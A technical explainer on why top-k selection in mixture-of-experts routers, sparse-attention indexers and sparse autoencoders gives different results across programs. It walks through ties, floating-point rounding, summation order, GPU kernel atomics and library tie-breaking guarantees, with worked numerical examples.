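# Making top-k selection reproducible: tie-breaking rules, score precision, summation order and selection margins

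## What is top-k selection, and how can two correct programs choose differently?

Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring candidates out of n, discards the rest, and returns a list of the k indices. Neural networks use it to reduce computation. A small, fast part of the model, the selector, scores every candidate, and the part that needs more computation then runs only on the candidates kept. Two correct programs often keep different candidates, even with the same weights and input, because of tied scores, rounding, or the order in which they add numbers. The differences arise at the boundary between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores.

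### Where models use it

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, in place of one large one. Its selector, called the router, picks a few experts for each token (a word or a piece of a word). *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the Qwen3 family of models. The router multiplies the token's activation vector by a weight matrix to get one score per expert, and keeps the k highest scores. A softmax turns these k scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

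The numbers here are small. OLMoE picks 8 experts of 64 and Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128; both are open models that *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines. The two models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) pick 6 of 256 and 6 of 384. But the choice recurs for every token in nearly every layer. (DeepSeek-V4 exempts its first three expert layers, where a fixed hash of the token's ID determines the experts. No scores, so nothing to round.)

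Sparse attention makes the same kind of cut in what a model reads from its context. In ordinary attention each token reads from every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduces a selector, the indexer, that picks which earlier positions are worth reading. For the current token t and an earlier position s it computes

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU( q(t, j) · key(s) )

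Here j runs over the indexer's heads, which are scoring units that work in parallel. The query vector q(t, j) and the head's weight w(t, j) come from the current token, key(s) is a vector from the earlier position, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is a weighted sum, over heads, of how well each query matches the key. Attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring positions out of as many as 128,000. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the formula but applies it to compressed entries, one for every four tokens, with 64 heads and a k of 512 or 1,024. At its full context of a million tokens, the indexer chooses from about 250,000 entries. *Twindex* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.2 among the other models that have an indexer.

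Interpretability researchers also use top-k selection. A top-k sparse autoencoder represents one of a model's activations using only the k strongest learned features, in the hope that a person can understand such a short list. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) defines the encoder as z = TopK(W(x − b)), where x is the activation, W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and TopK sets everything outside the k largest values to zero. A decoder rebuilds x from z. Dictionaries commonly have thousands to millions of features, with k in the tens or low hundreds.

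*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) writes the selected features as an index set S with exactly k members, and applies a ReLU before selecting them. If fewer than k features are active after the ReLU, the remaining places in S go to features tied at zero. This kind of tie is harmless because the code z is the same whichever of those features are chosen.

### How computers space and add fractions

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation in decimal. The values that a format can hold form a grid, and the grid gets coarser as numbers grow, with the gap between neighbours doubling at every power of two. Between 1 and 2 the gaps are:

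| Format | Significant bits | Gap between neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 11 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 |
| fp8 (E4M3 variant) | 4 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 |
| fp4 (E2M1 variant) | 2 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |

Rounding to the nearest grid value is off by at most half a gap. This gives the relative errors of 2⁻⁸ for bf16, 2⁻¹¹ for fp16 and 2⁻⁴ for fp8 that *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) lists. Both bf16 and fp16 take up 16 bits, but bf16 uses more of them for the exponent, which gives it a wider range but makes its errors eight times larger.

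These errors also accumulate before they reach the selector. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that when the 22-layer model TinyLlama-1.1B was run in bf16 and in fp16, the distance between the two sets of activations grew from 0.002 at the bottom of the network to 0.92 at the top. A selector in a late layer therefore scores inputs that already differ between the two runs.

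Adding is the other problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from an AI company, has a three-term example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Near 10²⁰, Python's 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. If the program does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1. This example is extreme, but the effect is routine. In the same post, repeatedly shuffling and summing a list of eight numbers produces 102 different totals. The answer therefore depends partly on the reduction order, the order in which a program adds the terms of a sum, and GPU programs choose that order for speed.

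### One small example, three flips

In this example, a selector keeps two of four candidates, numbered 0 to 3. Candidate 0 always gets a place with a score of 1.5, and candidate 3 scores too low at 0.5, so the other place goes to candidate 1 or 2. A flip is a candidate that one program selects and another does not, given the same input and weights. Flips can occur here in three ways.

**An exact tie.** Suppose candidates 1 and 2 both score exactly 1.0020. Then {0, 1} and {0, 2} are equally valid answers, because the definition of top-k selection does not rank equal scores. A program that breaks ties by choosing the smaller index, the usual rule, returns {0, 1}. A program without a tie-breaking rule may return either. *StreamIndex* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) points out that PyTorch's `topk` function guarantees no particular tie-break. The indexer's formula can itself produce exact ties, since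 any position whose query-key product is negative in every head scores exactly zero.

**Rounding can create a tie in only one program.** Let candidate 1 score 1.0020 and candidate 2 score 1.0035. In fp32 these scores are more than 12,000 grid steps apart, so candidate 2 ranks higher. In bf16 the adjacent representable values are 1.0 and 1.0078, with a halfway point of 1.0039, so both scores round down to 1.0. Both programs break ties by choosing the smaller index, but only the bf16 program has a tie, so it returns {0, 1} while the fp32 program returns {0, 2}.

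Rounding finished scores can create a tie between two candidates but cannot reverse their order, because rounding never puts a larger number below a smaller one. The order can reverse if a program rounds the inputs, such as the query and key vectors, before computing the scores.

In real routers, the gap between scores can be about as small as the spacing between representable values. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* reports a median gap of 0.047 to 0.078 between the k-th and (k+1)-th router scores in its mixture-of-experts tests. The routers run in bf16, where neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a typical gap between scores in that range would be about one step. The paper therefore acknowledges that some of the changed selections it counts may be exact ties.

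The number of scores also matters. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 distinct values, so 128,000 scores in bf16 must contain duplicates, though not necessarily at the boundary. *Guess-Verify-Refine* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's production kernel (GPU program) for DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks its scores in fp32.

**A near-tie that a different reduction order reverses.** A near-tie is a pair of scores that differ by no more than the numerical error in them. Let each score be a sum of three terms in fp32, as if from an indexer with three heads:

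Candidate 1: 1 + 0.00000005 + 0.00000005

Candidate 2: 0.00000004 + 0.00000005 + 1

The exact totals are 1.00000010 and 1.00000009, so candidate 1 should narrowly win. A program that adds from left to right starts candidate 1's sum with 1 + 0.00000005. The small term is less than half the gap to the next fp32 value, so the result rounds back to 1. The same happens with the last term, leaving a total of 1. For candidate 2, the program adds the two small terms first and gets 0.00000009. Adding 1 then rounds up to the next fp32 value, about 1.00000012, so candidate 2 wins.

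A program that adds from right to left gets 1.00000012 for candidate 1 and 1 for candidate 2, so it selects candidate 1. That is correct only because of how the terms happen to be ordered. If each candidate's terms were reversed, the left-to-right program would be correct instead.

Both programs work in fp32 and neither has a tie, so neither storing the scores at higher precision nor adding a tie-breaking rule would have prevented this flip. A DeepSeek-V4 indexer score involves 8,192 products (64 heads with vectors of 128 numbers) instead of three terms, so there are far more opportunities for such a flip.

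Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, observed flips of this kind when training small mixture-of-experts models repeatedly while changing little more than the order of additions. Xin compared router decisions that flipped with decisions that didn't at step 8, early in training. When one decision was drawn at random from each group, the flipped one had the smaller gap at the boundary 97 to 100% of the time.

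### Why the last bit matters here

In most of a neural network, an error in the eighth decimal place has little effect. Suppose the four candidates above were experts, and the layer took a softmax-weighted average of all four with no selection. Raising candidate 1's score by one fp32 step would then change its weight by about 0.00000002, and the output would barely change. With selection, the expert in second place has about 38% of the total weight (candidate 0 has the other 62%). A flip moves that 38% to another expert, which has different parameters and may compute something quite different. Even the smallest score change the format allows can cause a flip, and the resulting jump in the output is just as large as if the change had been bigger. Mathematically, the weighted average is continuous, but top-k selection is discontinuous, as *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether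 to Fix It* (2026) also notes.

Ma and colleagues measured how often two programs select different experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for running models, then passed the same text through Megatron, a program for training them. About 10% of router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. The programs' output probabilities also differed, with a KL divergence (a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions) of 0.0015. The divergence was only 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without experts), but the comparison is loose because Qwen3-8B is a different and smaller model. The researchers tested the effect of selection more directly by forcing Megatron to reuse the experts that SGLang had picked. This reduced the larger model's divergence to 0.00075, so differences in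 selection account for most of its excess over the dense model.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the same mismatch during reinforcement learning causes "abrupt shifts in the active parameter subspace". Its developers also make the training program reuse the earlier choices.

Selection does not account for every difference. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* held the routing fixed in compressed models and could attribute only 7 to 15% of the changed output decisions to routing at 4 bits, but 48 to 66% at 8 bits. This makes sense because 4-bit compression damages the whole network, whereas 8-bit compression barely changes its continuous parts, so discrete choices account for a larger share of the changed decisions.

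### The selected set, the output order, and what "deterministic" covers

Two programs can also appear to disagree when they have selected the same set but output it in a different order. For example, one may list its picks as 0, 2 and the other as 2, 0. A test that compares the two lists position by position would wrongly report a mismatch. Xia and colleagues stress that an indexer's scores choose an unordered set, which stays the same unless some score crosses the boundary. Jaber and Jaber compare sets rather than lists when they test their own kernel against a reference.

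The order of the output list can still affect later computation. Attention adds up contributions from the selected positions, and if a kernel adds them in list order, reordering the list can change the last bits of the result. The next layer's selector then gets slightly different inputs.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same program, on the same machine and input, gives the same bits every time. It doesn't guarantee that two different programs agree. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits each time. Then they multiplied a single row by a matrix and compared the result with the same row's result inside a batch of 2,048 rows. With entries ranging from −1,000 to 1,000, the two answers differed by as much as 1,669. Each answer is repeatable on the same setup, but the computation lacks batch invariance, the property that a token's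 result has the same bits whatever else is in the batch. Batch invariance requires kernels designed to provide it.

Guarantees are even weaker between separate implementations. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) does not guarantee identical bits across releases, across individual code changes, or between CPU and GPU. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compares two standard implementations of attention, one that rounds its intermediate results and one that keeps them in fp32. When both run in fp32, every output score agrees to within 0.0001. In bf16, the largest difference per prompt averages 2.08, and the highest-scoring next token changes on 8% of prompts.

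In Xin's training runs, two runs that split the work across processes in the same way were identical to the last bit. Runs that split it differently reached the same quality, but by the end of training 92% of their router decisions differed from the reference run's, because early flips had changed the weights, which caused more flips. Their predictions were 0.80 times as far from the reference run's as those of a model trained from a new random seed. For a dense model of the same active size, also in fp32, the figure was 0.12.

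## Why do GPU top-k kernels leave ties unresolved?

Many GPU kernels find the k-th highest score by counting, which gives the same answer every time. They then collect candidates in whatever order the GPU's threads happen to reach the output. If more candidates tie at the boundary than there are places left, that order determines which ones are selected. Preventing this takes extra work, and several major libraries skip it by default because any choice among the tied candidates satisfies the definition of top-k selection.

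### Finding the k-th score by counting

Sorting all the scores and keeping the first k does unnecessary work, because it also orders the candidates that the selector will discard. In *RadiK*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured a related task, choosing the next token from a model's vocabulary, and found that sorting took up to 28.9% of the total running time of a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A10 GPU. Radix select avoids the sort. It treats each score as an integer and finds the k-th highest by counting candidates a few bits at a time, starting from the leading bits.

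Floating-point scores must first be converted to integers that sort in the same order. Their bits hold the sign, then the exponent, then the remaining digits. Positive numbers already sort correctly when these bits are read as an integer, because a larger exponent makes a larger integer. But negative numbers have a sign bit of 1, so they sort above every positive number, and −2 sorts above −1. Flipping the sign bit of positive numbers and every bit of negative ones corrects the order. In fp32, the scores −2, −1 and 1 become 1,073,741,823, 1,082,130,431 and 3,212,836,864. PyTorch's *SortingRadixSelect.cuh*, part of its standard GPU code, does such a conversion.

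The conversion has two side effects in PyTorch's *CuTeDSL fp32 top-K kernels*, a newer set of GPU programs. NaN, the "not a number" result of an invalid calculation, becomes the largest integer, so a NaN score ranks above every real one. Floating-point formats also have both a +0 and a −0, which are equal as numbers but become neighbouring integers, so the kernel ranks +0 above −0 instead of treating them as tied.

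The rest of the method is easiest to follow with eight scores that are already four-bit integers. The selector keeps k = 4 of them, and the kernel processes two bits at a time.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 13 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| In binary | 1001 | 1101 | 0110 | 1001 | 0010 | 1001 | 1011 | 0100 |

The kernel first builds a histogram of the leading two bits. One score starts with 11, four start with 10, two start with 01 and one starts with 00. Adding up the scores from the top bin down gives 1, then 5, so the fourth-highest score must be in the 10 bin. Candidate 1, in the bin above, is selected. Candidates 2, 4 and 7, in the bins below, are rejected. That leaves three places for the four candidates in the 10 bin.

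Next, the kernel repeats the count for those four candidates, using their last two bits. One ends in 11 (candidate 6) and three end in 01 (candidates 0, 3 and 5). Candidate 6 takes one of the three places, so the fourth-highest score belongs to the other three candidates. The kernel now has every bit of that score, which is 1001, or 9. It also has a count of two places left for the three candidates with that score.

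Finally, it reads all eight scores again to collect the results. It selects candidates 1 and 6, which score above 9. Candidates 0, 3 and 5 score exactly 9, but only two places remain, and the counting doesn't determine which two candidates fill them.

Real kernels do the same with more bits. PyTorch's newer kernels take 8 bits at a time, so an fp32 score needs four passes with 256 bins each. If scores were spread evenly over the bins, one pass would reduce 128,000 candidates to about 500 and a second would leave about two. Li and colleagues use 12 bits, which cover the sign, the exponent and only the first three bits of the mantissa. If all the scores lie between 128.6 and 128.7, they land in one bin and the first pass eliminates no candidates.

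They handle such clustered scores by picking one score at random and subtracting it from all the others, which makes kernels up to 2.7 times as fast on difficult inputs. This looks risky for reproducibility because subtraction rounds, so a kernel that selects on the shifted scores may treat distinct scores as equal. For example, 0.00000001 and 0.00000002 both become −1 in fp32 after subtracting 1. A different random pick could keep them distinct, so the two scores might tie in one run but not in another, and a tie-breaking rule would not be enough to make the result reproducible.

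### Where the order gets lost

Apart from that random shift, the counting does not depend on timing. Thousands of threads add to the histogram at once, but they add whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. Every run on the eight scores above finds the same threshold, with two places left to fill.

The timing starts to matter when threads write out the selected indices. Each thread handles a few candidates and has no count of how many the other threads have kept, so it needs a way to get an unused place in the output list. The fast way is to use an atomic counter, a number in memory that a thread can read and increase in one uninterruptible step. The first thread to reach the counter gets 0 and writes to place 0, the next gets 1, and so on, so no two threads can get the same place. But the order in which threads reach the counter depends on how the hardware schedules them and how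 long each one waits for memory.

The version of PyTorch's newer kernel without a determinism guarantee uses two such counters. One assigns places in the output, and the other counts candidates that equal the threshold. A thread with a tied candidate first takes a number from the tie counter, and it takes a place in the output only if that number is below the number of places left. The same program can therefore select different sets from the same input on the same GPU. In the example, if different threads handle candidates 0, 3 and 5 and reach the tie counter in that order, candidates 0 and 3 get in and the selected set is {0, 1, 3, 6}. If they arrive in the order 0, 5, 3, the set is {0, 1, 5, 6}.

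The *persistent_topk_block_split* kernel from Modular, an AI software company, has the same race in its default mode. According to Modular's documentation, when there are more tied elements than remaining slots, the kernel's choice depends on the order in which warps (groups of threads that run together, usually 32) reach a shared cursor.

Threads run in blocks, and with large inputs the output can depend on the order in which the blocks finish as well as the order of threads within each block. If every thread in every block used a single counter, they would have to queue for it, which would slow the whole kernel down. Li and colleagues therefore give each block its own buffer and local counter. When a block needs to empty its buffer, it reserves a stretch of the output with a single addition to the global counter. This is much faster than having every thread update the same counter.

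The selected set can change only if more candidates tie at the threshold than there are places left. Otherwise, every candidate at or above the threshold is selected, and timing affects only the output order. The surplus of tied candidates can be large. Suppose an indexer must select 2,048 positions, but only 2,000 have positive scores. The last 48 places then go to positions that score exactly zero, and a long text may have tens of thousands of those.

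Many programs need only the scores, which are 13, 11, 9 and 9 whichever two tied candidates are selected. A test that compares the scores will therefore never detect the problem. A selector, however, passes on the indices, and these depend on which tied candidates were chosen.

Speed is the other reason. In an old forum thread, *Function torch.max() return indices inconsistency between cup and gpu*, a PyTorch user asked why the CPU and GPU returned different indices for equal values. The reply was that both answers were correct and that making them agree would make the GPU much slower. The current estimate is smaller, at least for repeatability on one GPU. PyTorch's *CuTeDSL override registrations for aten::topk* lists the non-deterministic kernel as about 5 to 10% faster. NVIDIA's RAFT library also used the faster method at first. In a change proposed in December 2023, NVIDIA (2023) described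 the existing code as choosing randomly among elements equal to the k-th value, and added an option, off by default, to prefer smaller indices.

### What the libraries guarantee

The documented tie-breaking rules differ sharply between libraries. The table compares PyTorch's *torch.topk*, NVIDIA's CUB (a library of GPU building blocks), FlashInfer (a library of kernels for running language models), JAX and TensorFlow (machine-learning frameworks), and *TopK* in ONNX (a standard format for moving models between frameworks).

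| Function | Documented treatment of ties |
|---|---|
| PyTorch `topk` | No guarantee; indices of tied elements may vary between calls |
| CUB `DeviceTopK` | No guarantee in the only mode available so far |
| FlashInfer `top_k` | No rule by default; options to prefer smaller or larger indices |
| JAX `top_k` | Smaller index first |
| JAX `approx_max_k` | No guarantee; the implementation determines which tied elements it keeps |
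| TensorFlow `top_k` | Smaller index first |
| ONNX `TopK` | Smaller index first |

Read literally, the JAX and TensorFlow rule is about output order. If two elements are equal, the one with the lower index "appears first". The rule also determines which elements are selected if the output is the first k entries of a full sorted list. A TensorFlow example confirms this reading. Its input is a list of 14 ones and zeros with ones at indices 0, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12, and for k = 3 the function returns indices 0, 1 and 3.

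ONNX explicitly breaks ties by index, a rule that PyTorch does not have. A PyTorch model exported to ONNX can therefore select different candidates from the original, even when both work as documented.

JAX's exception, `approx_max_k`, trades accuracy for speed. Its default recall target is 95%, so it may miss some of the true top k even without ties.

CUB has the most precise terms for these distinctions. NVIDIA's *Top-K* describes separate settings for the selected set and the output order. For the set, the determinism setting has three levels: no guarantee, the same set on every run on one GPU, or the same set on different GPUs of one architecture. A tie-break setting controls whether a deterministic selection prefers smaller or larger indices. Without a specified preference, CUB may use any repeatable rule, so a user would get the same tied candidates each time but couldn't predict which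 ones. With an explicit preference, the scores alone determine the set, and the two deterministic levels give the same result.

NVIDIA illustrates the settings with k = 3 and the keys 10, 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5, at indices 0 to 5. The 10 takes one place, which leaves two places for three 8s. (NVIDIA's explanation mentions four tied elements but lists only these three.) Here are some of the possible outputs from two runs, written as indices:

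| Settings | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No determinism, unsorted | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 1 |
| No determinism, stable sorting | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Deterministic, unsorted | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Deterministic, smaller index, unsorted | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Deterministic, smaller index, stable sorting | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

Stable sorting puts equal keys in index order, but it doesn't make the selected set repeatable. Without determinism, CUB may select index 2 in one run and index 3 in the next, even if it sorts each result correctly. A deterministic selection can still return the same set in a different order each time. Making the whole output repeatable requires all three settings.

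These are mostly plans for now. elstehle (2026) proposed the tie-break setting on June 3 in the pull request *Adds a cuda::execution::tie_break requirement*. CUB then implemented only the mode that doesn't guarantee which items are selected or their order. NVIDIA's reference page *cub::DeviceTopK*, which already covers functions added in version 3.5.0, still documents the same limit.

CUB will eventually default to stable sorting and a deterministic set, with ties going to the smaller index. For now, a program that states no requirements fails to compile, and programmers have to request "not guaranteed" and "unsorted" by name. This is a sensible precaution, since it prevents anyone who calls CUB directly from getting the weak mode by accident. People can still get it unknowingly through another library. For example, ggml, the library that the popular model-running program llama.cpp is built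 on, calls CUB's top-k where it is available, so ggml's users aren't guaranteed a deterministic set either.

FlashInfer also has separate settings for the selected set and its order, both off by default, but it uses "deterministic" differently from CUB. In CUB, the term applies only to the set, and the output order can vary. FlashInfer's `deterministic` option guarantees a repeatable output order for the selected set, on a fixed input and system, while `tie_break` controls which tied candidates are selected. Turning on only `tie_break` fixes the set but not the order, so someone who wants a stated tie-breaking rule and a repeatable list needs both.

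FlashInfer also uses one of several kernels, including CUB's, depending on the input's shape, its number format and the requested options. It offers its top-k function as a drop-in replacement for `torch.topk`, but neither function has a default tie-breaking rule, so replacing one with the other may change the selected set.

### Why a stable result in testing is not enough

A programmer who always sees a kernel return the smaller index first, even over many runs, can easily be wrong to conclude that this is its rule, as an experiment from October 2024 shows. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) developed an attack that depended on how `torch.topk` handled ties, so they had to find out what it did. In an appendix, they gave the function lists of identical values and requested every element. They used PyTorch 2.2.0 with CUDA 11.8, so the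 results describe only those versions.

In a top-k test with k equal to n, a GPU returned the indices of 33 identical values in order, from 0 to 32. With 32 identical values, its list began 31, 30, 28, 29, 25. A CPU returned the indices out of order at both sizes. Every element was selected in each case, so the test shows a change in output order but not in the selected set.

Yona and colleagues traced the difference to PyTorch's sorting code. For lists of up to 32 elements, it used a bitonic sort, which compares and swaps elements in a fixed pattern and can reorder equal ones. For longer lists, it used methods that keep equal elements in their original order. The reordering in short lists therefore doesn't come from a race between threads, and repeating the test at size 32 may well give the same scrambled order each time. The researchers avoided the problem by padding their inputs to more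 than 32 elements.

Someone who had tested only longer lists on a GPU would have seen ties consistently ordered with the smaller index first. PyTorch's documentation for that version did not mention ties, and the warning that tied indices may vary was added later. GLM-5's developers, among others, nevertheless relied on `torch.topk` for repeatable selection.

PyTorch's newer kernels show how such behaviour can change without breaking any guarantee. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the deterministic version of the new radix kernel matches the standard kernel in both values and indices, and resolves ties in input order. This implies that the standard kernel also resolved ties in input order in those cases. But where the new kernel replaces the standard one, PyTorch runs the deterministic version only if the user has turned on `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms`, and otherwise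 runs the version with atomic counters.

Whether the replacement happens depends on the score format, k and the number of candidates, which few users would think to check. PyTorch's registration code limits the new radix kernel to fp32 scores and k values of 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024. This rules out a router that picks 8 experts and DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer, which uses a k of 2,048, but DeepSeek-V4's values of 512 and 1,024 are supported. The number of candidates must also be a multiple of four, so if an unpadded list grows by one candidate at each step, only every fourth step can use the new kernel.

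The input must also have at least as many rows as the GPU has multiprocessors, the hardware units that run blocks of threads. If a selector handles one token per row, adding one token to the batch can therefore switch every row to a kernel that treats ties differently. A test with a small batch may never run the kernel that the model uses in production.

The same thing has happened with other operations. In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user reported that a previously repeatable operation no longer was. The reply was that PyTorch guarantees determinism for that operation only when `use_deterministic_algorithms` is on.

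## How is a fixed tie-breaking rule built into a fast kernel, and what does it cost?

Ranking candidates by score first and index second removes every tie, because no two candidates have the same index. Only one selected set is then correct, so every kernel that applies the rule must return it. Engineers build the rule into kernels by sorting all the candidates with a method that keeps equal ones in order, combining each score and index into a single number, or counting the tied candidates before writing any of them out. In the published timings, the overhead ranges from zero to three times the original running time. The largest overheads seem to come from a library switching to a kernel that uses less of the GPU, rather than from the tie-breaking itself.

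### Ranking pairs instead of scores

Jaber and Jaber write the rule as an order on pairs. If candidate i has score a and candidate j has score b, then

(a, i) ranks above (b, j) if a > b, or if a = b and i < j

This is a strict total order: of any two candidates, exactly one ranks above the other, and the comparisons never form a loop. Take the eight scores used earlier to explain radix select: 9, 13, 6, 9, 2, 9, 11 and 4, at indices 0 to 7, with k = 4. The ranking is now

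13 (candidate 1), 11 (6), 9 (0), 9 (3), 9 (5), 6 (2), 4 (7), 2 (4)

so the selected set has to be {0, 1, 3, 6}. A kernel that returns {0, 1, 5, 6} used to be correct and is now wrong.

For repeatability, a rule that prefers the larger index would work equally well. What matters is that every program uses the same one.

The definition covers only real numbers, so a kernel also needs explicit rules for NaN and −0. Without a rule for NaN, the order isn't total, because every comparison with NaN is false and a NaN score therefore ranks neither above nor below any other score.

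### Why splitting the candidates doesn't change the answer

Many selectors can't process all their candidates at once. A straightforward program for DeepSeek-V4's indexer stores one number for every combination of token, head and compressed entry before it adds up the heads. Jaber and Jaber calculate that these numbers take up 256 GB for a text of 65,536 tokens, more than the 140 GB on the NVIDIA H200 GPU they used. Their program scores one chunk of entries at a time, keeps the chunk's top k, and merges these into a running top k. It can process just over a million tokens with 6.21 GB of working memory.

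Under the total order, the chunk size does not affect which entries win, and Jaber and Jaber sketch a proof. The proof considers a program that reads the candidates one by one and keeps a list of at most k. The program adds every candidate until the list is full. After that, it compares each new candidate with the lowest-ranked one on the list and swaps them if the new one ranks higher. The theorem is that the final list is the true top k, whatever order the candidates arrive in.

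The proof is by induction. The list is correct at the start, when it is empty. Suppose that after j candidates, it holds the top k of those j. If the next candidate ranks above the lowest one on the list, it belongs in the top k and replaces that one. Otherwise, k candidates already rank above it, so it doesn't belong. Either way, the list is correct after j + 1 candidates, so it is correct at every step.

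Selecting the top k in each chunk and then merging therefore gives the same set as selecting from all the candidates at once. A candidate in the overall top k has at most k − 1 candidates above it, in its own chunk or overall, so the first round keeps it. The merge then ranks all the kept candidates together. For example, suppose candidate 0 is in one chunk and candidates 1 to 7 are in another. The second chunk's top four are 1, 6, 3 and 5. Adding candidate 0 and taking the top four again gives 1, 6, 0 and 3, the same set as before.

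If the program compares only scores, the proof fails at "the lowest one", because several scores may tie for lowest. Reading the eight scores from left to right, the program has a 13 and three 9s on its list when it reaches the 11. It has to drop a 9, but the scores don't determine which. If it reads from right to left and never swaps on a tie, it ends with {1, 3, 5, 6}.

The theorem also assumes that each candidate has one fixed score. If a kernel adds up the heads in a different order when the chunk size changes, the scores can change, and the theorem no longer applies.

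Jaber and Jaber acknowledge that their program doesn't implement the total order. It calls `torch.topk` on the raw fp32 scores, which has no specified tie-breaking, so they have to test for agreement rather than derive it from the theorem. They compared the chunked program with the straightforward one on texts of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, using random inputs designed to resemble DeepSeek-V4's, and every selected set matched. In wider tests that varied the chunk sizes and k, the lowest recall in any row was at least 0.998. This doesn't rule out a different selection, since one changed position in a selection of 512 gives a recall of 511/512, or 0.998. They note that guaranteeing agreement would require both programs to use a comparison that breaks ties by index.

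### Sorting every candidate

The simplest method is to sort all n candidates from highest to lowest with a stable sort and take the first k. A stable sort places tied candidates with the smaller index first, so ties need no extra code.

If a programmer runs a stable sort from lowest to highest and reads the result backwards, tied candidates come out with the larger index first. The eight scores would then give {1, 3, 5, 6}.

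A full stable sort wastes work on candidates that are then discarded. A radix sort of fp32 scores that handles 8 bits at a time writes all n scores and indices to new memory locations on each of its four passes, whereas radix select writes only counts until the end. The FlashInfer benchmarks discussed below don't include a full stable sort. It is still useful as a reference in tests, where being obviously correct matters more than speed.

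With a few hundred candidates, the difference matters much less. onnxruntime's *[CUDA] Optimize QMoE SoftmaxTopK router for small-batch decode*, a change to a program that runs ONNX models, replaced a router kernel that gave each row of scores to a single thread. The new kernels are faster because they share each row among many threads, and they still break ties by the lower index.

### Packing the score and the index into one number

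Another approach is to remove ties before the kernel runs. *DeepInfer-Mac* (Li, 2026) does this in a program that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a laptop. The model's indexer produces bf16 scores, and the program's selection routine leaves the kernel to resolve ties at the boundary. Li therefore gives each candidate a unique 64-bit integer key and selects the k largest keys. Any correct top-k kernel then returns the same set, even if it has no tie-breaking rule.

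The key has a part for the score and a part for the position. For the score, the program reads the 16 bits of the bf16 number as an integer b and converts it to an integer κ that sorts in the right order:

κ = b + 32,768 if the sign bit is 0

κ = 65,535 − b if the sign bit is 1

With j as the candidate's position, the key is then

key = κ × 2³² + (2³¹ − 1 − j)

Subtracting the position gives an earlier candidate a larger key. In the first section's rounding example, the scores 1.0020 for candidate 1 and 1.0035 for candidate 2 both round to 1.0 in bf16. The bits of 1.0 form the integer 16,256, so κ is 49,024 for both.

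| Candidate | bf16 score | κ | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 49,024 | 210,558,624,202,750 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 49,024 | 210,558,624,202,749 |

Candidate 1 wins because its key is larger by exactly one. A difference in position can never outweigh a difference in score, because one step in κ adds 4,294,967,296 to the key, while the position part is at most 2,147,483,647. If candidate 2 had the next bf16 value up, about 1.0078, its key would be 210,562,919,170,045 and it would win.

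The second formula corrects for negative scores the same way radix select does. It gives −1 a κ of 16,511 and −2 a κ of 16,383, so −1 correctly ranks higher.

The formulas give +0 a κ of 32,768 and −0 a κ of 32,767, so a candidate scoring −0 would rank below a later candidate scoring +0, although the two scores are equal. Li avoids this by changing −0 to +0 before applying the formulas. Indexers can produce −0 because their ReLU outputs many zeros, and a zero times a negative head weight is −0.

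Without special treatment, a NaN would rank above positive infinity or below negative infinity, depending on its sign bit. Li replaces NaN with negative infinity, which puts it last. At one stage of this model's selection, each query's own block of text gets a score of positive infinity so that it ranks first, and the replacement prevents a NaN from displacing that block.

PyTorch's newer kernels do the opposite on both points, ranking NaN highest and +0 above −0. Two programs can therefore both break ties by the smaller index and still select different candidates. A complete tie-breaking rule has to cover zeros and NaN as well as ordinary equal scores.

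Packing increases memory use, since each key takes eight bytes and a bf16 score takes two. The key uses 48 of its 64 bits, so a radix select that handles 8 bits at a time needs up to six passes instead of two. A well-designed kernel could skip the passes over the position bits unless too many candidates tie at the boundary. Li gives no separate timing for the key, and this program would be poorly suited to measuring it because it spends much of its time reading experts from the laptop's SSD and generates less than one token per second as a result.

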